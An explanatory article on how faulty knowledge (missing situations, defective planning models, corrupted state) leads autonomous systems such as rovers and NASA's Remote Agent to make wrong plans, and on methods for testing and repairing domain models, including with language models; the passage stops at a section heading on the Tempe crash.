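# Knowledge faults in the decision-making of autonomous systems: missing situations, faulty heuristics and corrupted operational state

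## What an autonomous system knows and how that knowledge can be faulty

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Examples include planetary rovers, driverless cars and software agents that consult a language model at each step of a task. *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems* (Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, 2004) defines such a system by its functions. It selects and executes actions through planning, execution control, situation recognition or diagnosis, and it may also learn. The group worked at LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, France, where much of the vocabulary for how these systems fail originated.

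An autonomous system can be stopped by a flat tyre or a dead battery, like any other machine, but it can also go wrong while every part works as built, because the information behind its choice was false or incomplete. The usual software design for robots has three layers. A functional layer at the bottom runs the sensors and motors, an executive layer turns a plan into sequences of elementary operations, and a decisional layer at the top produces the plan. The decisional layer has no direct contact with the robot's surroundings and plans from a description of them, which may be wrong.

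### Knowledge and inference

The decision component, called a "decisional mechanism" in the dependability literature, is the part of an autonomous system that selects actions. It consists of knowledge, which is whatever it reasons from, and an inference mechanism, which is the procedure that draws conclusions from that knowledge. In a planner, a program that works out a course of action in advance, the two are stored separately. The knowledge is a domain model that describes the objects, the possible actions and their constraints. The inference mechanism is a planning engine that searches the model for a sequence of actions that reaches the goals.

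*Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) describes a simulated planetary rover built on this pattern and used to study the effects of mistakes in the model. The rover's goals are to photograph rocks and other science targets at coordinates measured from its starting point, transmit to an orbiter during windows fixed in advance, and return to its starting point. In the hardest setting, it begins at the centre of a 12-metre square with five places to photograph, four transmission windows and five long, thin obstacles. The planner has no advance information about the obstacles, so the rover has to find its way round them as it meets them.

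The rover's domain model lists these actions: preparing to move (which also allows recovery from earlier navigation errors), initialising the camera, aiming it, taking a photograph, transmitting, and driving from A to B. The LAAS group wrote two versions of the model. In one, A and B can be any Cartesian coordinates. In the other, they are named places, such as the start or a particular rock. This version needs an extra action for driving from an arbitrary spot to a named place, because a failed drive can leave the rover somewhere without a name. If the developers had forgotten that action, the planner could not have planned how to get a stranded rover moving again, however well its engine searched.

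The engine treats the mission as a set of variables with constraints on them, some of which express the goals. It assigns values one after another, checking that every constraint still holds. It contains nothing about rocks or orbiters, so with a different domain model it could plan for a museum guide. The knowledge also includes the operational state, which is what the system currently treats as true about itself and its surroundings. This state can change by the minute and includes the rover's position and the goals still open.

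Lussier and colleagues call an inference mechanism sound if its conclusions are true under the system's assumptions, complete if it will eventually draw any true conclusion, and tractable if the time and memory it needs to do so grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in teaching slides on knowledge representation, define the first two using entailments, the statements that must be true if the premises are. Sound reasoning produces only entailments, and complete reasoning produces all of them.

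For the rover, soundness means that any plan the engine returns would work if the model were true. Completeness means that the engine will find a plan whenever the model permits one. Tractability is the hardest to achieve, because five photo sites can be visited in 120 different orders and ten in 3,628,800, even without considering transmission windows. For many types of planning problem, no known method stays fast as the problem grows, so designers often give up some soundness or completeness for speed. They do this with heuristics, estimates or rules of thumb that steer the search.

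Soundness is defined relative to the system's assumptions, so proving that an engine is sound does not make the domain model any more trustworthy.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which people treat as the same thing in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or hypothesised cause of an error. It is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise.

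Suppose a developer records a closing time for the rover's fourth transmission window that is thirty seconds too late. This wrong value is the fault. It may lie dormant for many missions, because under most plans the rover finishes transmitting well before the window closes. Then a detour delays the rover, and the planner schedules a transmission for the last twenty seconds of the recorded window, when the real window has already closed. The fault is now active, and the impossible entry in the plan is the error. A failure occurs if the rover transmits after the orbiter has gone and the data never arrive. But an obstacle might first force a new plan without the bad entry, which would remove the error and leave the fault undiscovered.

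Avižienis and colleagues judge correct service by the system's intended function rather than its written specification. A rover can therefore follow its specification exactly and still fail if the specification left something out. The fault is then in the specification, and people may recognise it only from its consequences. Many gaps in a domain model probably begin as gaps in someone's description of what the machine would encounter.

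The chain also runs from one component to the next. Suppose a memory cell in the rover's positioning software changes value. The software now holds a false coordinate (an error), and when it passes the coordinate on, it has failed as a component. For the planner, this failure is an external fault, which enters its knowledge as a false statement about where the rover is. Even if the domain model and engine are both flawless, the plan will start from the wrong place. Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault can harm a system only through an internal weakness. Here the weakness is the lack of any check on the coordinate, which is a design decision. So faults that occur during operation tend to do harm in combination with a weakness from the design stage.

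Two more of their distinctions apply to knowledge. Human-made faults include omissions, where someone failed to act, as well as wrong actions. They also include deliberate faults made without ill intent. These are bad decisions, typically trade-offs that developers made to keep performance acceptable or costs down, and developers often recognise them as faults only after the system has misbehaved. A heuristic adopted to make a planner fast enough fits this description.

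Testing catches some of these faults, but Avižienis and colleagues observe that most development faults left in large, complex software are elusive. They become active only under rare combinations of internal state and external requests, and they are hard to reproduce.

### The LAAS classification

Lussier and colleagues carried this vocabulary over to decision components in 2005, in *Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems*. They sorted faults in knowledge by the moment at which they enter. Here are the classes, with an invented instance of each on the rover:

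| Fault in the knowledge | When it enters | What it might look like on the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered situation | Design | No action in the model applies once a wheel sinks into sand |
| Missing training examples | Design | A rock detector whose training images all date from midday |
| Imperfect choice criterion | Design | A rule that always favours the nearest rock, at the price of a transmission window |
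| Missing or wrong programmed information | Design | A window's closing time that is thirty seconds late |
| False dynamic information from a sensor | Operation | A slipping wheel that registers as distance travelled |
| False dynamic information from corrupted memory | Operation | A changed bit in the stored position |

These faults differ in how easily a reviewer could have caught them. A reviewer can find the wrong closing time by comparing it with the orbiter's timetable. The sand can't be checked this way because the model has no entry for it, and the midday images may all be good images. The nearest-rock rule is even harder to call wrong, because it contains no statement that could be false and works well on most missions. No review before launch could have found the slipping wheel or the changed bit, because the knowledge was correct at launch.

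The classes overlap in borderline cases. The missing sand entry fits equally well under missing programmed information and uncovered situations. The difference seems to be whether the developers considered the situation at all, which is not easy to determine.

Concern about faulty knowledge predates autonomous robots and goes back to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The 1982 article *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* describes two ways such a program can acquire faulty knowledge. The expert's own knowledge may be incomplete, inconsistent or partly wrong, or correct knowledge may be transferred to the program incorrectly.

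The LAAS classification drew on two later works about the risks of such systems. One was *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1989), a 76-page report by a working party of the UK's Council for Science and Society, chaired by Margaret Boden. It covered finance, health, education, law and the military. The working party gave some of its strongest warnings about systems that take consequential action with no human in the decision loop, though it was pleasantly surprised to find few dangerous applications so far. Fox (1990), in *Safe expert systems*, cited the report for its calls to restrict unsupervised systems in safety-critical situations. Richard Thomas, in the *Book reviews* (1990) of *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, complained that its chapter on how the systems work lacked depth on the difficulty of engineering reliable ones.

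The other work was *Safe and Sound* (2000), a book by John Fox and Subrata Das, who worked at a cancer research institute on software for the care of real patients. Fox (2001) explained in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* that this led them to build on formal logic, which they hoped would give some guarantee of quality and integrity.

In *Expert systems for safety-critical applications*, Fox, Hammond and colleagues (1994) pointed out that advice may be unsafe even when the knowledge base has no demonstrable errors and the programs that apply it run as intended, because knowledge is always incomplete, is often uncertain, and has limits that people may understand poorly. They called this the problem of consequential safety and thought it inevitable wherever a field is not fully understood. The problem is more serious for a rover, which acts on its own conclusions, than for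 a system that advises a doctor, who can disregard bad advice.

### Robustness and fault tolerance

If nobody can remove every fault, the system has to cope with those that remain. The LAAS group's later paper *Fault tolerant planning* also takes this view, arguing that even formal verification and intensive testing cannot guarantee a planner free of residual development faults. Robotics and computing have different traditions of coping with faults, and the group's 2004 paper tried to define the boundary between them.

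The Santa Fe Institute recorded seventeen definitions of "robustness" from different sciences. Lussier and colleagues narrowed it to the delivery of correct service in adverse situations that arise from an uncertain environment, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change in the light. They define fault tolerance as the delivery of correct service despite faults in the system's own resources, such as a flat tyre, a broken sensor or a software bug. Avižienis and colleagues instead define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, so they treat adverse situations outside the system as faults too.

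The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Replanning, a standard robustness technique, works when a boulder blocks the rover. The planner makes a new plan from the current position and the remaining goals, and this succeeds because the model was right and only the terrain was unexpected. Replanning helps much less when the model contains a wrong closing time, because the same engine uses the same false entry and can repeat the mistake. Overcoming that fault requires different knowledge, such as a second model built with different design choices. The LAAS group tested this approach on the rover by deliberately damaging one of its two models.

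Lussier and colleagues conceded that the border between fault tolerance and robustness is not always easy to find in practice, especially around input and output devices. A dark image may mean dusk or a failing camera, and the planner receives the same pixels either way. Faulty knowledge is also hard to classify. They assigned incorrect or incomplete knowledge to fault tolerance when it results from a deficiency in the system, and incorrect knowledge to robustness when it results from the system being unable to observe enough of its environment. A situation the model does not cover, such as sand, could fit either category, since the sand is in the environment and the gap is in the model. It is probably more useful to count it as a knowledge fault, because the model is the part an engineer can fix.

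### When the weights are both

Neural networks lack the clear separation between knowledge and inference mechanism found in the systems discussed so far. A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function and sends the output on. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the examples.

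A network's weights are both its knowledge, since they contain whatever it has retained from training, and its inference mechanism. A planning engine has rules for getting from premises to conclusions, and those rules stay the same whichever model it loads. The multiplication and addition in a network contain no such rules. The weights determine which features of an image count, how they combine, and when the combination amounts to "rock". Without the weights, there is no separate reasoning procedure for an engineer to examine.

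Lussier and colleagues note that soundness and completeness usually hold for state-space search and constraint planning but not for neural networks. One can prove a planner's engine sound once and then examine whether its model is correct. A neural network has no separate engine to prove sound, and no written list of assumptions under which its conclusions would be true.

Faults are also harder to diagnose in a neural network. The wrong closing time is in one line of the domain model, and an engineer can correct it in a minute. When a rock detector misses rocks at dusk, there is no such line to correct. The cause could be too few evening images, wrong labels or a badly chosen training objective. Any of these would leave the weights somewhat wrong, and an engineer ordinarily can't tell which one occurred by reading them. The LAAS classes still work for networks as a list of mistakes developers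 can make, but they no longer help engineers locate a fault in the system.

The distinction between design and operation is not always clear. A neural network's weights are set during training but held in memory while the system runs, so a flipped bit there changes both what the network has learned and how it reasons. If a system keeps learning in the field, a false sensor reading can alter the weights, and the error can remain long after the sensor has recovered. Agents built on language models combine opaque weights with notes and retrieved records in plain text that anyone can read.

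*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which is considered infeasible for machine learning. A domain model is much easier to inspect, because an engineer can find a single false entry and trace by hand how it leads to the wrong plan.

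## How correct reasoning from a faulty model produces a wrong plan

Even a sound planning engine can check a plan only against its domain model, so it cannot detect errors that the plan inherits from the model. This is easy to follow in a model small enough to work through by hand.

### A rover with one photograph to deliver

Researchers usually write domain models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). It gives every action preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action starts, and effects, the changes it makes. A state is a set of facts. Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, give the standard rule for moving from one state to the next. An action *a* can run in state *s* if *s* contains all of its positive preconditions and none of its negative ones. The new state is then

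*s′* = (*s* \ eff⁻(*a*)) ∪ eff⁺(*a*)

which means the old facts without those the action makes false, plus those it makes true.

The rover model below adds a clock and a battery that holds up to 12 units of charge.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from A to B | Rover at A; no known obstacle between A and B; at least 4 units | Rover at B and no longer at A; 4 units fewer | 20 min |
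| Photograph | Rover at the rock; at least 1 unit | Photograph in memory; 1 unit fewer | 5 min |
| Recharge | Rover in sunlight | Battery at 12 units | 30 min |
| Transmit | Photograph in memory; window open throughout; at least 3 units | Orbiter has the photograph; 3 units fewer | 10 min |

At minute 0 the rover is at its base with 10 units. The rock is in sunlight, the base is in the shade of a cliff, and the transmission window runs from minute 60 to minute 80. The goals are for the orbiter to have the photograph and for the rover to be back at base. The planner looks for the plan that finishes earliest.

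Driving out, photographing, transmitting and driving home take 4 + 1 + 3 + 4 = 12 units, two more than the rover has. It must therefore recharge, which it can do only at the rock. It can't transmit from home, because the two drives, the photograph and the recharge take 75 minutes, so the transmission would run until minute 85. It must instead transmit from the rock, no earlier than minute 60, and it gets home at minute 90.

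| Minutes | Action | Battery afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | Drive to the rock | 6 |
| 20–25 | Photograph | 5 |
| 25–55 | Recharge | 12 |
| 55–60 | Wait | 12 |
| 60–70 | Transmit | 9 |
| 70–90 | Drive to base | 5 |

Recharging before taking the photograph works equally well, so even this tiny problem has two best plans.

### Five defects, one at a time

If the developers leave the Recharge action out of the model, the modelled rover has only 10 units of energy for a mission that needs 12. After an exhaustive search, a complete engine correctly reports that the model permits no plan, even though the real rover could recharge and finish the mission.

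A missing precondition has the opposite result. Without the requirement that the window be open, the rover no longer has to wait, and the planner finds plans that finish at minute 85, five minutes earlier than the correct plan. All of them start the transmission at minute 25, 55 or 75, so some or all of it falls outside the real window. The planner picks one of these plans because it is faster. Optimisation makes this kind of defect worse, since breaking a rule that the model omits often saves time or energy.

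An extra constraint can be harder to notice. Say a cautious developer requires 10 units before any drive, when 4 would do. The correct plan leaves the rover with 9 units after transmitting, so the constraint rules it out. The best remaining plan transmits, then recharges, and gets home at minute 120. An engineer who sees this plan succeed has little reason to ask why it took half an hour longer than necessary. If the rover had to be home by minute 100, the planner would find no plan.

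Now suppose the model wrongly lists "orbiter has the photograph" as an additional effect of Photograph. In the resulting plan, the rover drives to the rock, takes the picture and returns home at minute 45 with one unit left. Both goals hold in the model's final state, but in reality the photograph is still in the rover's memory. Every action in this plan succeeds when the rover carries it out, so a monitor that watches for failed actions would raise no alarm.

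The last defect is in the initial state. The four actions are correct, but the gauge reads 12 units when the battery holds 10. For a rover with 12 units, the fastest plan is to photograph the rock, drive straight home and transmit from there at minute 60. That rover would get home with the three units it needs to transmit, but the real one gets home with only one. It is then in the shade, where it cannot recharge, and has too little charge to drive back into the sun.

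### Unstated facts and contradictions

The transition rule relies on the closed-world assumption, which is easy to miss. A state lists the facts that are true, and the engine treats every unlisted fact as false. People read railway timetables the same way, assuming that no train leaves at 10:15 if none is listed. Without this assumption, a model with 100 places could need up to 9,900 extra entries, one for each ordered pair of places, just to record that no boulder lies between them.

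Because the engine treats unlisted facts as false, an omission becomes a false statement. If the developer of the rover model forgets to write that the rock is in sunlight, the engine concludes that it is in the dark. Recharge can then never run, and the planner finds no plan. If the developer forgets a boulder on the route, the engine concludes that the route is clear and sends the rover into it. The first omission blocks a usable action and the second allows a dangerous one because of how the developer phrased the preconditions. If Drive required a route confirmed as clear, a missing entry would keep the rover where it was. That phrasing seems preferable for safety-related facts, although it will leave the rover idle more often. An engine could instead treat unlisted facts as unknown, but it would then have to plan for both possibilities or send the rover to look.

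A model can also contain contradictory statements, from which a system that reasons by classical logic can prove anything. Suppose the system has loaded an old orbiter timetable and a new one, and holds both "the window is open at minute 30" and "the window is not open at minute 30". The first statement implies that the window is open at minute 30 or the orbiter has the photograph, since an "or" statement is true when either half is. The second statement rules out the first half, so the orbiter must have the photograph. The system has now proved its goal met before the rover has moved. It could prove in the same way that the rover is on the Moon. The reasoning is valid because contradictory premises are never all true, so there is no situation in which they hold and the conclusion is false.

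The effect of a contradiction depends on the engine. A planner that represents a state as a set of facts cannot hold both statements, because a fact is either in the set or not, so one timetable silently overrides the other. An engine that looks for values satisfying a list of constraints finds none and reports that there is no plan. In a program built from if-then rules, the result may depend on which rule runs first.

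### Why defects stay dormant

Each of the defective rover models would still work on some missions. The missing Recharge action makes no difference when a mission needs 10 units or fewer. The missing window precondition would have done no harm if the window had run from minute 20 to minute 90, because every 85-minute plan would then have kept the transmission inside it. A defect in an action becomes active only when the planner uses that action in a state where the wrong line changes the result.

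Real models have more conditions, and some defects appear only when several of them occur together. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes a bug in the planner of the Remote Agent, an AI program that controlled a NASA spacecraft in 1999. The bug appeared only for particular combinations of three continuous quantities: the time the ion engine needed to start up, the time until the next navigation window, and the duration of the turn from the engine's orientation to the first asteroid. The team found it by luck while integrating the software. Finding such a bug through random testing also takes luck. In an invented example, if each of three independent quantities falls in its bad range once in 20 runs, all three do so together once in 8,000 runs, and a set of 289 random tests has less than a 4% chance of including such a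 run.

### Checking a model before deployment

The oldest checks are for rule bases. In this tradition, which includes *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a program lists every combination of the conditions that the rules mention and looks up which rules apply to each. For example, a rover's rules might mention two conditions, whether the transmission window is open and whether the battery is low, which give four combinations. If no rule covers a low battery with a closed window, the program reports a missing rule. If one rule requires transmission whenever the window is open and another forbids it whenever the battery is low, the program reports a conflict. The list grows quickly (20 yes-or-no conditions give 1,048,576 combinations), and it includes only conditions that somebody thought of. Smith and colleagues considered a related technique, which works backwards through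 the rules to find inputs that lead to different conclusions. They could not see how to apply it to a planner, because a planner's search connects inputs to outputs in a much more complicated way.

The routine tool for checking a planner's output is a plan validator, such as the open-source program VAL. It replays the plan through the model, checking every precondition and, at the end, the goals. Because it uses the same model as the planner, it can detect mistakes made by the planning engine but not mistakes in the model. Given the defective rover models, VAL would accept the premature transmission and the 45-minute mission that delivers nothing.

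A validator checks one plan, whereas a model checker searches all the states the model can reach for one that breaks a stated property. Erős, Bengtsson and Åkesson (2023), in *Fault localization for intelligent automation systems*, explain how the technique can also serve as a planner. The developer uses the checker to test the claim that the system never reaches its goal. Any counterexample is a plan, and if there is none, the checker has proved that no plan exists. To find defects, an engineer would instead check a safety requirement, such as "the rover never transmits while the window is closed". For the model without the window precondition, the checker would return a counterexample in which the rover drives to the rock, takes the photograph and transmits at minute 25. The engineer learns of the defect without waiting for a mission that triggers it. But someone must have thought of the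 requirement, and the number of states can become unmanageable. Smith and colleagues judged that proofs of this kind might be possible for some requirements but that the general problem is almost certainly undecidable, meaning that no procedure could settle every case.

A proof that no plan exists also gives a developer very little information about the mistake, which is why Erős and colleagues call it the least favourable test result. An anomalous plan, which reaches the goal but breaks a specification, at least helps locate the mistake. If a plan moves an item before picking it up, for example, the move action probably lacks a condition. When no plan exists, they remove parts of the model until one appears. Their algorithm first removes whole resources, such as the gripper or the scanner of a factory robot, then individual variables belonging to the suspicious resources, and finally lists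 the operations that mention the suspicious variables. On the rover without a Recharge action, removing the battery would make a plan appear, so the battery would be suspicious. The algorithm would then list Drive, Photograph and Transmit. It could not list the action that the developer forgot, so a person would still have to identify it.

### The oracle problem and the Remote Agent

Every test needs a way to decide whether the result is right, which software engineers call an oracle. This is easy for a program that sorts numbers but hard for a planner, because a planning problem rarely has only one right answer. Powell and colleagues decided against detecting errors by comparing the output of two planners, since valid plans for the same problem can be quite dissimilar. Failure to produce a plan does not necessarily indicate a fault either, because in the hardest terrain of their rover simulations,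 even a planner without injected faults was often unable to find one.

NASA had to address this problem before it let the Remote Agent take control of Deep Space 1. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes an on-board planner, an executive that carried out its plans, and a diagnosis system that inferred the state of the hardware from a model. Nobody on the ground would review a plan before it was carried out, so the planner had to be trustworthy in advance.

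Spacecraft engineers first reviewed the requirements in plain English. The testers then translated these requirements into formal logic and built an automatic oracle that checked each plan against them. According to Tech Briefs, the checking software held the plan as a database, expressed each constraint as a query, cross-checked redundant information within the plan, and reported whether and how the plan satisfied every constraint. A second, trivial oracle checked that the planner had produced a plan in time. Because the requirements existed in both the domain model and the first oracle, the oracle could still contain a precondition that a developer had left out of the model. Both would lack a requirement that nobody had written down, and only the engineers' review could have found the omission.

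There were billions of possible inputs, so the team also had to choose which to test. It described the inputs by 20 parameters, including the start time, the camera's condition and the duration of turns, and picked a few values for each. One set of 126 cases covered every pair of values for any two parameters. This method needs few cases, because their number grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. But each case differed from the normal mission in many ways, so when one failed, it was hard to see why. The team therefore added 119 cases that each changed a single value from a baseline known to work.

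The single-change cases exposed 104 bugs, and the pairwise cases exposed another 25. A further 64 were found by other means, so the two systematic test sets missed a third of the 193 known bugs. Pairwise testing is not guaranteed to expose faults that occur only when three particular values are combined, and the testers had chosen the values largely by intuition. Smith and colleagues knew of no coverage measure for planners, so they could not say how much of the model their tests had exercised.

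Even with an automatic oracle, running and analysing 289 cases took six work-weeks, mostly because people had to interpret the failures and update the tests whenever the domain model changed. The most realistic equipment was scarcer still, and Nayak and colleagues ran only ten tests in four weeks on one of the high-fidelity testbeds. The team concentrated on variations of the missions it expected to fly, one lasting 12 hours and one lasting six days. In March 1999 the spacecraft project objected to switching off the camera and limited the use of the engine, so the team had to replace the six-day mission with a two-day one. Fortunately, the new mission exposed no new bugs, as there would have been little time to fix them.

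The Remote Agent flew in May 1999. It had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives when an anomaly ended its two-day run early, and it met the rest in a six-hour run later that week. Smith and colleagues report that the planner itself showed no faults in flight, but that they had no objective measure of its reliability. A few days of faultless planning are good evidence about similar missions but weak evidence about others. Feather and Smith's *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* describes how that technique developed from pilot studies into a working tool.

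### Automatic repair

When a test shows that a model is wrong, repair tools try to find the faulty line automatically. *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) describes a program that takes plans that are known to work but that the model rejects, and finds the smallest set of edits that makes the model accept them. The program repaired all but one of the flawed models in its benchmark within a second.

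Plans known to work can reveal constraints that are too strict, but not a missing precondition, because a model that is too permissive still accepts every working plan. In 2025, Lin and colleagues therefore added counterexamples, which are plans that the model accepts but that fail in reality, each marked with the action that fails. For each plan that the model misclassifies, their program finds a set of edits to the model, at least one of which is necessary. It then looks for the smallest selection of edits that includes at least one from each set.

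Any fact that is false at minute 25, when the premature transmission occurs, could be the missing precondition, including "the window is open" and "the rover is at base". Adding either one blocks the bad plan with a single edit, so the program could choose the wrong one. If it added "the rover is at base", the planner would send the rover home before transmitting, and the transmission would run from minute 75 to minute 85, past the end of the real window. Adding a successful plan in which the rover transmits from the rock at minute 60 rules out this edit.

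The group planted random errors in 15 standard planning models. Repairs based on both kinds of plan corrected about 44% of the errors on average, compared with 26% for repairs based only on known-good plans. In two further models, the planted errors left every correct plan acceptable, so the older method found nothing to repair, while the new one corrected every error. The repaired models from the random experiment gave the right answer on every supplied plan, even though, on average, more than half of the planted errors remained in them without affecting those answers.

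Two recent papers address this limit. In *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, Sheng and Bercher replace finite lists of plans with requirements in temporal logic, which can describe what all plans must have in common. An engineer could then forbid every transmission outside the window with a single requirement. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) retains several possible repairs and measures the cost of the decisions that a system makes before the correct repair is known.

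Unlike these programs, language models can use the names that developers give to actions and facts as clues. A reader who sees an action called Transmit and a fact called "window open" can guess that they belong together. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, gave damaged versions of 12 standard planning models to language models with downloadable weights and compared the proposed edits with the true corrections. They scored the match by F1, which combines the share of proposed edits that are right with the share of errors found, and is 1 for a perfect repair. The symbolic program scored 0.49 and the best language model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87. Language models had improved quickly, since the best one released in 2025 scored only 0.53.

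On average, however, the language model's repairs satisfied only 82% of the test plans, while the symbolic program's repairs satisfy all of them by construction. On one planning model, Thoughtful, the figure fell to 6%. Showing the test plans to the language models raised the best average to 92%, which is still too low for a tool that works alone. The benchmark is also public, so the correct versions may have been in the language models' training data. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher propose using a language model to rank the plausible edits and a symbolic program to ensure that the tests pass, but they have not built this combination.

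### Models written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models to turn ordinary text into planning files, which creates a new source of faulty knowledge. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six language models on goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92% correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Even at that rate, one goal in 25 is wrong, and a sound planner given that goal will produce a valid plan for the wrong outcome.

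Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, examined whole problem files, including the objects, initial state, goal and quantity to optimise. The domain model was given and correct. Their system accepted a file only if it was well formed, a planner could solve it, the plan passed validation by VAL, and a second language model acting as critic rated the file faithful to the text. If a file failed a check, the system could try again, up to three attempts in all. The researchers compared the final files with reference versions withheld from the system. The table shows the results for problems involving time or numerical quantities, a third of which concerned rovers.

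| Language model | Example in the prompt | Accepted by all checks | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 73% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 98% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 97% | 13% |
| Opus 4.7 | No | 93% | 25% |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | 100% | 22% |

The gap overstates the number of errors, because a file can differ from the reference and still describe the task correctly. A match required the same objects, facts, goals and optimisation target, though names could differ. For some simpler problems, the group could test whether two files meant the same thing, and on those GPT-5.5 was right in 93% to 100% of cases and Opus 4.7 in all of them. The strongest models in the study were therefore dependable on simple tasks, but it remains unclear how often they were wrong about time and quantities. The mistakes that Rosa and colleagues identified include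 incomplete initial states, which become false under the closed-world assumption, and missing optimisation targets, which allow the planner to return a wasteful plan.

The critic was the only one of the system's four checks that compared the file with the user's request. The group examined 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. Three of the 12 files the critic accepted misrepresented the task. At least in this small sample, a language model was therefore of limited use as an oracle.

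Other researchers judge the generated files by what happens when a plan runs. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which language models write both the domain model and the problem file for 23 domains, and a simulator executes the resulting plans. The simulator uses a separate, correct model, so it would stop the rover's premature transmission, which VAL would accept. A successful run tests only the parts of the model that the plan used, so *PDDLCoder* does not claim that the generated files mean the same as the originals.

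## Adverse situations the developers did not cover

Even with a correct model, a simulator can expose a bad plan only in situations that its developers built into it. In the field, an autonomous system also encounters adverse situations, which are circumstances outside normal operation that can prevent it from doing its task correctly. The system may have no knowledge about some of them.

### How a situation goes missing

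Suppose a planetary rover has sunk into soft sand and is spinning its wheels. The developers could have left soft sand out of the rover's knowledge at any of several stages of development.

A rover stuck in sand may be unable to recover for several reasons. The team may never have imagined the situation, because the landing site looked rocky in every photograph. A geologist may have raised it at a review, but the team left it out of the requirements because it meant to keep the rover away from dunes. The requirements may mention sand, but nobody wrote a recovery procedure. Or the team may have written a good procedure, in which the rover backs out when its wheels turn but its position stays the same. If the rover works out its position by counting wheel turns, the position will seem to change and the procedure will never start.

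The stuck rover would look the same in each case, but the remedies have little in common. Field trials and outside experts can reveal situations the team failed to imagine. If the requirements omit a situation, someone has to reopen the decision to leave it out. An unreliable trigger needs a different sensor or test. A missing procedure is probably the easiest fault to find, since a program can check for it without any information about sand.

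*Symbolic Fault Injection for Plan-based Robotics* (Meywerk, Herdt and Drechsler, 2022) examines how the plans of a robot that fetches and delivers objects respond to failed actions. When a basic action goes wrong, it raises a named failure, which a handler elsewhere in the plan is supposed to resolve. Grasping, for example, can fail because the robot finds no motion that reaches the object, or because its gripper closes completely with nothing inside. If no handler resolves the failure, the whole plan stops. The researchers assumed that any basic action could fail at any time in any of its listed ways, and their program followed every path that could result. The most complex plan had 59,161 paths, and following them all took less than ten minutes.

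All eight high-level plans contained failures that could stop the robot. Some of these failures had no handler. Others had one, but one of the handler's own actions could also fail, a combination that simulations would rarely produce. Because the researchers assumed the worst about every action, their result doesn't indicate how often a real robot would stop. The method also covers only the 13 types of failure that the developers had listed, so a plan could pass the analysis and still be unable to handle a type that wasn't on the list.

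Checking that triggers and procedures fit together is harder because developers often put them in different layers of the software. *A skill fault model for autonomous systems*, which presents an analysis method tried on a drone, reports that no generic technique can guarantee that all these mechanisms are consistent.

### The qualification problem

Developers can't avoid all this by listing every exception in advance. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, explained why with the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. It must not leak or be chained to the bank. However long the list becomes, a reader can always add another condition. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

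It affects every action in a domain model. The Drive action in the small rover model had three preconditions, concerning position, known obstacles and battery charge. A full statement of when driving works would have to be

*q*₁ ∧ *q*₂ ∧ *q*₃ ∧ (nothing else prevents it)

where the *q*s are the three written conditions and ∧ means "and". The rover can check the written conditions, but no sensor can check the bracket. If the developers leave the bracket out, the rule is false in some circumstances. If they insist that the rover verify it, the rover will never move.

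The usual compromise is for the system to assume that nothing else is wrong unless it has information to the contrary. McCarthy formalized this kind of reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, unlike in classical logic. The rover sets off assuming that the ground is firm and drops the assumption when it learns otherwise. This lets it act, but its safety then depends on noticing that something is wrong, and the designers have to decide in advance which signs of trouble it will look for. The developers of a neural network rely on the training examples to include the exceptions.

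### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, addresses harm that road vehicles can cause even when no part has malfunctioned. The cause may be a gap in the specification or a sensor that performs as designed but not well enough. The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous.

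| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian on a marked crossing in daylight | Low sun that the developers know will blind the camera |
| **Unknown** | An odd-looking trailer that the car happens to avoid | An odd-looking trailer that the car takes for open road |

Developers can shrink the known hazardous area by redesigning the vehicle or restricting where it drives. To shrink the unknown hazardous area, they have to search for new hazards through road tests, simulations and analysis. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, rather than proof that no unknown hazards remain. Such proof would be impossible because of the qualification problem.

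The four areas describe one version of the software. An update can make a harmless scenario hazardous, and the developers' records will still list it as harmless until something goes wrong. It is also unclear who has to know about a scenario for it to count as known, since a vehicle's testers may be familiar with something that its software does not account for.

### The Tempe crash

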